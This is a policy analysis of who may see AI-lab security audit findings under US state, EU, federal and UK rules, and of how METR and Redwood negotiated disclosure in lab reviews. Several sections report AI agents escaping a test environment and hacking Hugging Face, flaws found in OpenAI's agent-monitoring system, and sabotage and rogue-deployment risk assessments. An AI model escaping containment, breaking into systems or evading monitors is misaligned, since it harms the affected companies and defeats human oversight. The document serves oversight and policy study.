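Illinois took most of its framework and incident provisions from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026. Both laws allow redactions on the same grounds and require developers to explain each one and keep the redacted text for five years. In California, large developers send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff who need to know. The summaries, incident reports and employees'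 reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. From 2027, the Office must also publish a yearly anonymised and aggregated report on incidents, leaving out anything that would compromise a developer's security or trade secrets. Because the law covers so few companies, readers may still be able to guess which ones the report describes.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so California officials can read what a lab claims in its framework about how it protects unreleased weights, but they get no outside opinion on whether the claim is true. Labs have 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, as Latham & Watkins points out, and again must report weight theft only if someone dies or is hurt.

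New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have let state officials read a lab's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Illinois legislators could have used that wording for the audit report, which would have let the Attorney General check the redactions. Amendments later rewrote much of the New York law to resemble California's. It now uses the same size thresholds as the other two states and, like Illinois, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It requires registration every two years but no audit.

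California returned to the subject in September 2026 with two laws about auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the more important one, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), on 9 September. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls this "a first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. However, the law explicitly does not require developers to hire these auditors.

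Designated auditors will report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only on their own standards and methods, their governance and funding, and changes to the information in their applications. They don't have to report what they found at any lab. They may redact these reports on the same grounds as labs in Illinois, and must likewise explain their redactions. Unlike the Illinois law, this one requires the agency to take lapses in auditors' cybersecurity into account when it decides how to suspend or remove them. This is sensible, because an auditor with several labs as clients could become a better target for attackers than any one of them. An audit under a recognised standard can also serve as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, in a lawsuit over harm that an AI system caused, so some findings may become public through the courts.

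The other law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, with some special arrangements for accountants. Here too the report goes to the audited company. An earlier draft would have forbidden auditors to disclose confidential information except in certain circumstances. The official digest of the signed version no longer mentions this ban, but it gives only examples of the standards auditors must meet, so the ban may remain.

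### The European Union

The EU's AI Act lets officials see much more of the sensitive material and requires them to protect it. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category that normally starts at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They don't have to commission an outside security audit.

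The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to give the AI Office their safety frameworks, and a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. They may redact the model reports only where national security laws require it. Each model report describes the security measures that protect the model and should include any available reports by outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow.

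This arrangement comes closer than any other current one to giving a regulator the findings of a security audit, but it could still produce very little. Signatories need outside security reviewers only if they lack the expertise themselves, and the lab may have negotiated the confidentiality terms that limit what reaches the AI Office. The public gets even less, because signatories publish summarised versions only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out whatever would weaken their security or expose commercial secrets.

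The Code treats theft of weights differently from the American state laws. Labs must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights out of the lab, and the first report is due within five days. EU regulators should therefore learn of a theft within a week of the lab noticing it, while Illinois regulators would not be told until someone was hurt.

Article 78 requires officials handling this information to keep trade secrets and other protected material confidential, ask only for data they strictly need, and protect what they hold with adequate cybersecurity measures. They must delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. Illinois has no full reports to guard, but the AI Office has chosen to hold them, so labs depend on how well its staff follow Article 78.

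The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and that month it sent out requests for information about security practices. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it requires and set a deadline. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That threat is far more serious than the one in Illinois. The answers may also stay useful to a spy for longer than a list of open flaws would.

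### Washington

The US government once planned to collect similar information. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the most powerful models to report on the physical and digital security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies could have asked for confidential treatment, which the Act protects unless the president finds that withholding the information would be against the interest of national defence.

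One federal office would then have held a description of the defences at every large American lab. Officials could easily have compared the labs' defences, but so could anyone who broke into their network. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule became final.

His own approach is voluntary. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) says that in June 2026 he ordered a scheme for the government to examine the most capable models before release. The news site Semafor reports that the White House has discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for evaluating such models' cybersecurity risks, is asking labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, and doesn't plan to publish the details. AI safety advocates have criticised this secrecy. Semafor's columnist says nobody would accept secret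 tests of drugs or cars, but argues that there isn't much to hide yet and that the government has good reason to keep private some of what it learns about offensive cyber capabilities.

The criticism is stronger for the test methods than for the results, because outsiders can find mistakes in a published method, as they can in a published cipher. A result that shows how to make a model attack a network is more like an unpatched vulnerability. The framework covers what a model could do to other people's computers, so it need not give the government any information about whether someone could steal the model.

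On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers. Each company monitors its models in training and use, partly to stop them from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes any problems. A third-party auditor assesses the controls, and an independent board committee reads the internal and external audit reports and enforces repairs.

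The commitments, as the law firms describe them, don't include sending the auditor's report to the government or publishing a summary of it. This means there are very few copies to steal, but outsiders have only the company's word that the audit took place and went well. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Its subject is also narrower than a security audit, since an auditor who checks whether a model can misbehave unnoticed might never look at who can read the weight files.

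The administration and the companies have since agreed on dates, according to the White House's account of their 3 December meeting, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim for a board committee to review its compliance. This timetable is almost a year ahead of the first Illinois audits, so officials will probably have no right to see the earliest outside audit reports produced under any of these American arrangements.

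The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, may see some of these findings anyway. It has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and the law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The commission would have an obvious reason to request an audit report that contradicted a company's public claims about its security. But the investigation covers only particular companies and doesn't give the government a regular supply of findings. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. Trump announced the group on 4 October 2026, and its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days later, about the beginning of February 2027.

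### Britain

The United Kingdom has no law on the safety of the most capable AI models, and its AI Security Institute tests them with the companies' permission. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for much stronger oversight. It listed ten gaps, including no independent verification of companies' safety claims and no mandatory incident reporting. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents or give access to new models before release.

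The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, this regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and suspend services. Companies would have to report near misses as well as incidents. Depending on how "near miss" is defined, that could include an intruder reaching a model's weights without hurting anyone, which the American state laws leave out. The Society also reports that the committee thinks companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits on risk, and on what evidence. The regulator would receive a lot of sensitive evidence, and any bill would have to specify how much of it Parliament and the public could see.

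Prime Minister Andy Burnham moved some way towards the committee's position on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails on which he wants international agreement, including openness by developers about what they know, quick reporting of incidents, and checks by independent experts. He has asked companies to be transparent but has not announced a legal duty. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he also told MPs attackers had used AI tools in a cyberattack that hobbled the Department for Work and Pensions. Labs that hesitate to hand over their findings can now cite that attack as an example of the risk to government computers.

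### Who sees which version

The table shows who receives each version of an audit report. Where no audit is required, it shows what officials and the public get instead.

| Arrangement | Full report | Redacted report | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, from 2028 | The lab and its auditor; the state only through a lawsuit, an insider or the lab's choice | The Attorney General, the Agency and the public | The public |
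| California, SB 53 | No audit required | No audit report; the public sees the lab's framework, with redactions | The state gets confidential summaries of internal-use risks; the public gets aggregated incident reports from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | No audit required | No audit report; the public sees the lab's framework | The public gets summaries of the lab's own risk assessments when it releases a model |
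| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | The audited company, if it chooses to have an audit | Nobody is entitled to one | Nobody is entitled to one; the state gets a description of each designated auditor's methods |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office gets the lab's own framework and model reports, plus outside security reviews where confidentiality terms allow | No separate version | The public, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
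| White House accord | The company, its auditor and a committee of its board | Nobody is entitled to one | Nobody is entitled to one |
| United Kingdom | No audit required | No audit required | No audit required |

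## What have outside reviewers of AI labs been allowed to disclose?

Outside reviewers have already read confidential material at AI labs and published their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done so repeatedly, and four of its reviews between October 2025 and October 2026 each had different terms. The labs took part voluntarily, and the reviewers did not write for a regulator. The reviewers mostly studied whether AI models might act against their developers' wishes, which concerns safety more than how well a lab protects its model weights. But in each case they had to agree with the lab on what the public could read, as a security auditor would.

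### Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models would contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work or otherwise acting on their own. It judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. In August, Anthropic had given METR, an outside reviewer, both the full draft and the version it planned to publish. It also asked METR to comment publicly on the proposed redactions without revealing anything confidential.

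METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the report's redactions. The reviewers considered how much Anthropic had removed and of what kind, whether they agreed with its stated reasons, whether the result fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether anything missing mattered to their own disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, covering details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ between generations, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. METR accepted the two stated reasons, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets.

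METR pushed back on one point. The case for low risk rested partly on the claim that the newer model was not dramatically more capable than an older one, and the evidence for this was redacted. At METR's suggestion, the final version disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing behind the newer model. The figure itself is still undisclosed, but readers know which argument depends on it. METR could not verify the estimate directly.

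Some of the exchange stayed private. METR published the checklist of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, but not Anthropic's answers. When METR asked for more detail on one answer, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the answer might have been wrong, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Readers can't see what the resolved issues were, just as the public wouldn't see corrections to a draft audit finding.

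Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could check METR's review before publication. METR understood this as a check for leaks, not a chance to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes. Anthropic linked to the review from its announcement, although Anthropic's report team did not endorse every concern in it.

The LessWrong post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* calls this kind of redaction scheme "a great way to do risk reports without leaking sensitive information". It also says that METR's interviewing of an employee would help address the worry that labs lie about their tests. That is generous, because METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time of publication.

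METR repeated the exercise in 2026 with Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. A review covers only the version the reviewer read, so METR (2026) promised an update if Anthropic made changes that materially affected METR's opinions. METR disclosed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns another Anthropic report, that its reviewers had earlier read five passages missing from the public version. Such a count gives outsiders a rough idea of how much they cannot see.

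### Four labs and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assesses whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, could start running inside these companies without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each lab. After each lab decided which of its non-public facts METR could use, METR wrote one public report.

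No lab had the right to approve the public report. METR sent the labs a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments. This arrangement increased METR's independence, but it has not become standard. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post about it.

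The labs in the four-company review had a different kind of protection. Until a lab had approved the use of any of its non-public information, it could withdraw without giving a reason and without METR telling anyone. The public therefore can't know whether a fifth lab started and withdrew. A lab that disliked its private report would have had the strongest motive to withdraw, so the published results may look better than those of a compulsory review would. The option to withdraw probably also helped the remaining labs negotiate over individual facts, because METR would have lost everything a departing lab had shown it.

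METR acknowledged other compromises. Labs could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information, and METR noted this only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed some interesting supporting details without telling readers where. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a regulator would want such comparisons when deciding where to send its few inspectors.

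### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, investigate on its premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They published their account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August. It was 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own report, published the same day, was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

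The reviewers and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, including one that OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover the extent of the security compromise, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the quality of its investigation and planned repairs, which a security regulator would probably ask about first. The reviewers listed these exclusions, so readers can at least see that the 91-page report is not a security audit.

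OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could redact anything else that was not already public. When it redacted something, the two sides looked for wording that would tell readers roughly what was missing. According to one such note, OpenAI removed some context about how a model was trained and used, to protect its intellectual property.

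OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning, whereas the private report contained more than 100 extracts. Wijk and colleagues therefore paraphrased some of the other extracts in curly brackets. Security auditors could easily copy this method, which lets readers distinguish the evidence from the reviewer's description of it, even when the lab won't release the original.

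The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to rely on the company's attestation that the records it supplied were unredacted. They noticed no sign of redaction. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so they do not vouch for it.

### A 61-page report and a short post

The fourth review is the closest to a security audit, and the public learned least from it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system it uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

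Outside reviewers of OpenAI's AI monitoring system found several vulnerabilities and wrote a 61-page report for the company. The public got a broad summary, as the reviewers had agreed in advance. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the published account, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had done so, unlike in some earlier work.

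OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards in its live systems. The reviewers published this assurance but said they had not verified it, so in audit terms the findings were closed on the lab's word alone. There was no reason to publish the technical details, but a retest would have required little loss of secrecy, and publishing its result would have revealed nothing about the flaws.

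The reviewers said the pilot was not meant to give the public full transparency about the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a CNBC report. They also expected future evaluations to be more transparent. The pilot was a reasonable trial of giving outsiders deep access, and the secrecy may have made OpenAI more willing to show them its code. But a regulator reading the public post would know that there had been problems and that the company considered them solved, and could not check either claim.

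### What a redaction statement can tell a reader

Both the four-company report and the Hugging Face report have a line at the top that METR calls a redaction summary statement. In the Hugging Face report, the reviewers say that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

The reviewers arrive at the statement after they have negotiated the text. They write a version that draws on everything they saw, and the lab marks what it wants to remove. The two sides then try to agree on a neutral description of each important gap, which goes into the text where the gap occurs. If the lab refuses any description of something that the reviewers consider important, the reviewers qualify the statement at the top. A qualified statement about an audit that included the invented Finding 14 might read:

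> The lab redacted nothing important to our conclusions, except where noted and for one matter in section 4 that we could not agree on how to describe.

A reader can infer that the auditor saw the missing passage, that it bears on the conclusions, and that the lab would not accept even a vague account of it, but can't infer that the passage makes the lab look bad. In the Anthropic review, the redactions that mattered to METR's judgement concerned evidence in the company's favour. A regulator with the power to demand documents would still know which section to ask for.

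The statement is weaker than METR's treatment of Anthropic's redactions because it covers only the last of those four questions, whether the missing material mattered, and not whether the lab had a good reason to remove anything. A broad conclusion can remain true after many redactions. Suppose the auditor of the invented lab concludes that the lab broke its own access policy. The lab could remove the fact that nobody logged the account's use, and the auditor could still truthfully issue an unqualified statement, since the unencrypted weights are enough to support the conclusion. A regulator would never learn that somebody might already have copied the weights.

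The reviewers' statement also doesn't cover what they never saw or had agreed not to investigate. It depends on their opinion of what is important, which METR concedes was a subjective judgement in the four-company review. A lab can also prevent a statement by leaving early, where the terms allow it, or by negotiating terms like those of the monitoring pilot. Still, the judgement is made by an outside reviewer who has read the missing text, whereas in Illinois only the lab will explain its redactions.

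### Can the reviewers be independent?

A lab that can edit a review and decide whether the reviewers may return has power over them, even if it never threatens them. Critics raised this objection in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a new round of reviews. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce are to work with the company's internal models and some of its staff.

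OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. The magazine argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what the reviewers examine. (Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses.)

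The terms on publication are better than those on access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which the reviewers in the monitoring pilot could not do. Apollo may publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Transluce has stricter terms and can't share results about internal-only models with the public.

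Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before reviewers publish them. This is sensible for unresolved findings, but the delay needs a time limit so that slow repairs don't keep findings unpublished indefinitely.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to, thezvi reports. OpenAI had ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they could make other employees more guarded with reviewers, and no clause about redactions would reveal what those employees left out.

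METR does not deny that its relationships with labs affect its work. In the four-company review, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Wijk and colleagues write that while drafting and negotiating, they were aware that a harsh experience might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say they stand by their substantive claims regardless, and argue that bringing independent researchers into a live investigation sets a valuable precedent. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free model use to analyse the records.

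The published work partly supports this reply. The Hugging Face report contains much that no company would choose to publicise, and METR's review of Anthropic kept three significant disagreements, so the labs' rights did not produce flattering reports. However, outsiders can't check whether smaller omissions have accumulated. These may hardly matter in a broad assessment of risk, but they would matter in an audit against a law, where the regulator needs to hear about each breach even if it doesn't change the overall assessment.

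Mandatory audits would remove some of the pressure on auditors, because a lab couldn't threaten to stop having them. Some pressure would remain because an Illinois lab will still pay its own auditor. METR avoids this problem through its policy of refusing payment.

### How METR guards what it learns

AI companies worry that reviewers could carry their secrets to rivals, according to The Straits Times. METR, which holds material from several labs at once, has published an outline of its precautions as of February 2026.

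METR sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within METR, and puts the level at the front of document and channel names so that nobody has to remember it. Only the researchers evaluating a non-public model can see its output. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which lab made it. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

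The policy includes examples of easy mistakes that can leak information without any hacking and that encryption would not prevent. A meeting title can appear on the display outside a conference room. A researcher who confirms that METR does not have access to one model reveals something about the others. A bet on a public forecasting site can reveal inside knowledge.

METR staff may comment on a lab only on the basis of public information. This protects the labs, but if a legislator asks a METR researcher for an informal opinion of a lab's safeguards, the answer should leave out everything the researcher learned inside the lab. The terms for formal publication therefore matter more, because formal publication is almost the only way for that knowledge to reach anyone else.

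METR requires hardware-backed logins from approved devices, monitors its systems for signs of intrusion, and commissions or conducts security tests and audits at least once a year. An outside auditor has examined its controls, and METR published the result online as METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025). SOC 2 is a standard audit for companies that handle other people's data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. A regulator that planned to leave sensitive findings with a reviewer, and consult them there, would have good reason to ask for the stronger Type 2 report.

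## Which confidential channels can carry findings to a regulator?

METR protects what it learns at AI labs through contracts and careful habits. When a power company, an airport or a bank tells a US agency about its weaknesses, specific laws and regulations protect the information, and an official who leaks it risks dismissal and sometimes prison. Congress hasn't written such a law for security audits of AI labs. Some existing protections might cover these audits, and we can test how far they apply using the invented Finding 14, about the unlogged account that could read model weights.

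### Could the government classify the finding?

The strongest protection is classification, the system of Confidential, Secret and Top Secret markings. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and specially authorised officials may classify information for the first time, so neither a lab nor its auditor could classify a report. The official must be able to describe how disclosure would damage national security, and the information must fall into one of eight subject categories. Finding 14 would probably meet both requirements. One category covers vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security, and an official could easily describe the damage if a foreign government copied a leading AI model.

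The obstacle is ownership, because the order applies only to information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. The lab commissioned the audit and owns the report, so only "control" could apply, and the order doesn't define it. The 1995 White House order that it replaced defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. No agency originated Finding 14, so one that merely received a copy would have a weak claim to control it, though the missing definition gives government lawyers some room to argue.

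The government could avoid the problem if NSA staff tested the lab's storage or an agency hired the auditor. The report would then be "produced by or for" the government, and an official could classify it. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up the voluntary scheme for examining new models before release, relies on government work of this kind to measure how good AI models are at cyberattacks. It calls for a classified process in which the NSA's director makes the final determination. It doesn't mention audits of the labs' own security.

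The 2009 order also requires government contractors and licensees, which would include any lab with a federal contract, to protect information they produce that they believe needs classification and send it to the relevant agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide. The lab in the example also has 30 days to fix the account, so the agency could take until the finding is no longer dangerous. The finding would also still have to pass the ownership test.

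An agency's notes on several labs are more likely to be classified than one lab's report. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately. A government table comparing the open findings at five labs would be the government's own product, and it would be more useful to a spy than any one lab's report.

Classifying a finding would burden everyone who had to act on it. Readers must have a clearance (a favourable eligibility decision), a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know the information. Top Secret clearances have often taken more than six months in recent years. Normally only US citizens can get a clearance, and AI labs employ many foreign engineers, so the person responsible for fixing the evaluation account might not be allowed to read about it. The lab would also need a government sponsor, approved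 storage and separate computers, and the most sensitive intelligence material requires a specially built room. Illinois state officials would face the same requirements.

Agencies can reduce these drawbacks by putting the sensitive part in a classified addendum. For Finding 14, that would be Appendix C, which gives the steps to reproduce the problem. The rest of the report would stay unclassified, including the fact that the lab's published policy was untrue. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, and if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, they must leave it unclassified.

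Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the special materials they need or using those materials to produce energy is "Restricted Data" until the government declassifies it. No official has to decide to classify it, and it doesn't matter who owns it. People call such data "born secret" because even a bomb design that a physicist worked out at home would be secret as soon as it was created.

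The courts have hardly tested this idea against private citizens. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which was based largely on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the principle.

Extending the born-secret rule for nuclear weapon designs to weaknesses at AI labs would remove both the ownership problem and the delay. But weapon designs stay dangerous for decades and few people need them, while many lab engineers come across badly configured accounts in an ordinary week. Under such a rule, each of those engineers would hold a state secret and need a clearance to do routine maintenance.

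### Protection without classification

For sensitive information that isn't classified, Congress and the agencies have created separate categories for the industries that worried them most. Agencies can also use most of these categories to refuse a records request. The table compares six of them.

| Category | Legal basis | What triggers protection | Who may read it | Penalty for disclosure | May the regulator use it for enforcement? |
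|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 | A company volunteers it to CISA, with a required statement | Federal, state and local officials who need it to protect infrastructure | For federal employees, a fine, up to a year in prison and removal from office | Not without written consent from the company and the programme's manager |
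| Sensitive Security Information (transport) | Federal transport-security law and regulations | The content is of a listed type, such as a vulnerability assessment for a federal security programme | Officials and transport staff who need to know | Civil penalties; discipline for federal employees | Yes |
| Safeguards Information (nuclear plants) | Atomic Energy Act, section 147 | The content describes a plant's detailed security measures | People who need to know and have passed a background check | Civil penalties; prosecution for wilful violations | Yes |
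| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Chemical-security law, lapsed in July 2023 | A facility or official produces it under the security programme | Trained people who need to know | Civil penalties | Yes, with classified-style handling in the proceedings |
| Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information | Federal Power Act, section 215A | The energy regulator or the Energy Department designates it | Officials, and outsiders with a good reason who sign an agreement | Sanctions for agency staff; loss of access and possible legal action for outsiders | Yes |
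| Confidential supervisory information (banking) | Banking agencies' regulations | Supervisors or the bank produce it for supervision | The agencies, and the bank's staff and advisers within limits | Possible prosecution and action against the bank or its staff | Yes, this is its main purpose |

In five of the six categories, the regulator can use a finding against the company that has the weakness. The exception is PCII, which is also the only category not limited to a particular industry.

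If Finding 14 came from an airport and concerned access to its baggage-screening system, transport rules would protect it. They cover vulnerability assessments that will go to the federal authorities in support of a security programme, whether the airport volunteers them or the authorities require them. The authorities could then fine the airport without publishing the technical details.

The transport rules also show how secrecy can expose whistleblowers to punishment. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. The agency dropped the plan and later fired him for disclosing Sensitive Security Information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that whistleblower law protected him, because the law's exception required a statutory prohibition and only a regulation had prohibited the disclosure. If a new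 category for AI labs put the prohibition in a statute, employees could have less protection than MacLean had, unless the category included a safe way to report a dangerous weakness.

Nuclear plants have stricter rules. Staff must lock up Safeguards Information when nobody is using it and may not process it on a network that unauthorised people can reach. These rules would suit Appendix C, which only a few people need, but would be awkward for a finding that a whole infrastructure team has to work on.

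Grid operators have a more flexible arrangement. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can designate information as sensitive for renewable terms of up to five years, and it can let outsiders read the material under a non-disclosure agreement. A similar arrangement for AI labs could let a university researcher check whether the regulator had understood a lab's problem, but each outside reader would add another place from which the finding could leak.

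In banking, an examination report belongs to the supervisor, and the bank may not publish it without permission. This rule covered the supervisors' findings about Silicon Valley Bank. A lab under such a system couldn't announce that its audit had gone well or quote the report to warn customers about Finding 14. But banks can give supervisors legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule for labs would help with the problem Cooley raised about security reviews that labs commission through their lawyers.

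### The problem with "voluntary"

Of the six channels, only PCII could cover an AI lab today. Its regulations, eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*, apply to information about critical infrastructure's ability to resist attack, including security testing and risk audits. Protection starts when CISA's programme office receives a properly labelled submission and continues until the office decides that the material doesn't qualify. This is much faster than waiting 30 days for a classification decision.

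The lab would first have to count as critical infrastructure, meaning systems so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Stealing the weights would leave the lab's own copy working, so the danger in Finding 14 doesn't fit this definition. But if hospitals, banks and government agencies depend on the lab's models, the lab could argue that an outage would be debilitating. Once it qualified, information about any compromise of its systems could be covered. The rules also cover computer systems that indirectly affect the viability of critical infrastructure, which might help a lab with such customers. It is uncertain how the programme office would decide.

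The submission must also be voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, a submission is voluntary if the agency that receives it has not used its own legal authority to compel it. For PCII, that agency is the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. So if Illinois law required a lab to have an audit, and the lab then chose to send the full report to CISA, CISA's copy could still qualify.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) status covers what the lab sends to the PCII programme office, so a copy sent directly to Illinois would depend on state law alone. Passages the lab had already published on its website would not qualify, whoever received them. A federal law requiring AI labs to submit audit reports to the Department of Homeland Security would create the greatest need for PCII protection, but the reports would fall outside it because the department would be compelling them.

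A regulator would have trouble using a finding that arrived this way. Agencies that receive PCII may use it to protect infrastructure, but not for other regulatory purposes without written consent from both the company and the programme's manager. CISA could help the lab in the example fix the account. It could also warn other labs about the same mistake if it concealed the source, which is hard with so few labs. But officials couldn't rely on the submission to fine the lab for its untrue policy.

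A lab might also try to use PCII to keep its findings out of a lawsuit. The regulations restrict the use of protected information in civil cases, including drafts and copies that the company has kept. A lab that sent its full report to CISA could therefore argue that the Illinois Attorney General may not use the lab's own copy in a civil lawsuit. The Attorney General could respond that state authorities may still obtain information independently, citing an older codification of the statute reproduced in OpenJurist's *6 USC 133*. A court would have to decide how the two provisions apply when the lab's copy and CISA's copy contain the same words. PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §673* also notes that a submission doesn't satisfy any other filing requirement, so the lab would still owe Illinois its redacted report.

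The criminal penalty is limited too, because it applies only to federal employees. A state official who leaked PCII could be punished only under other laws.

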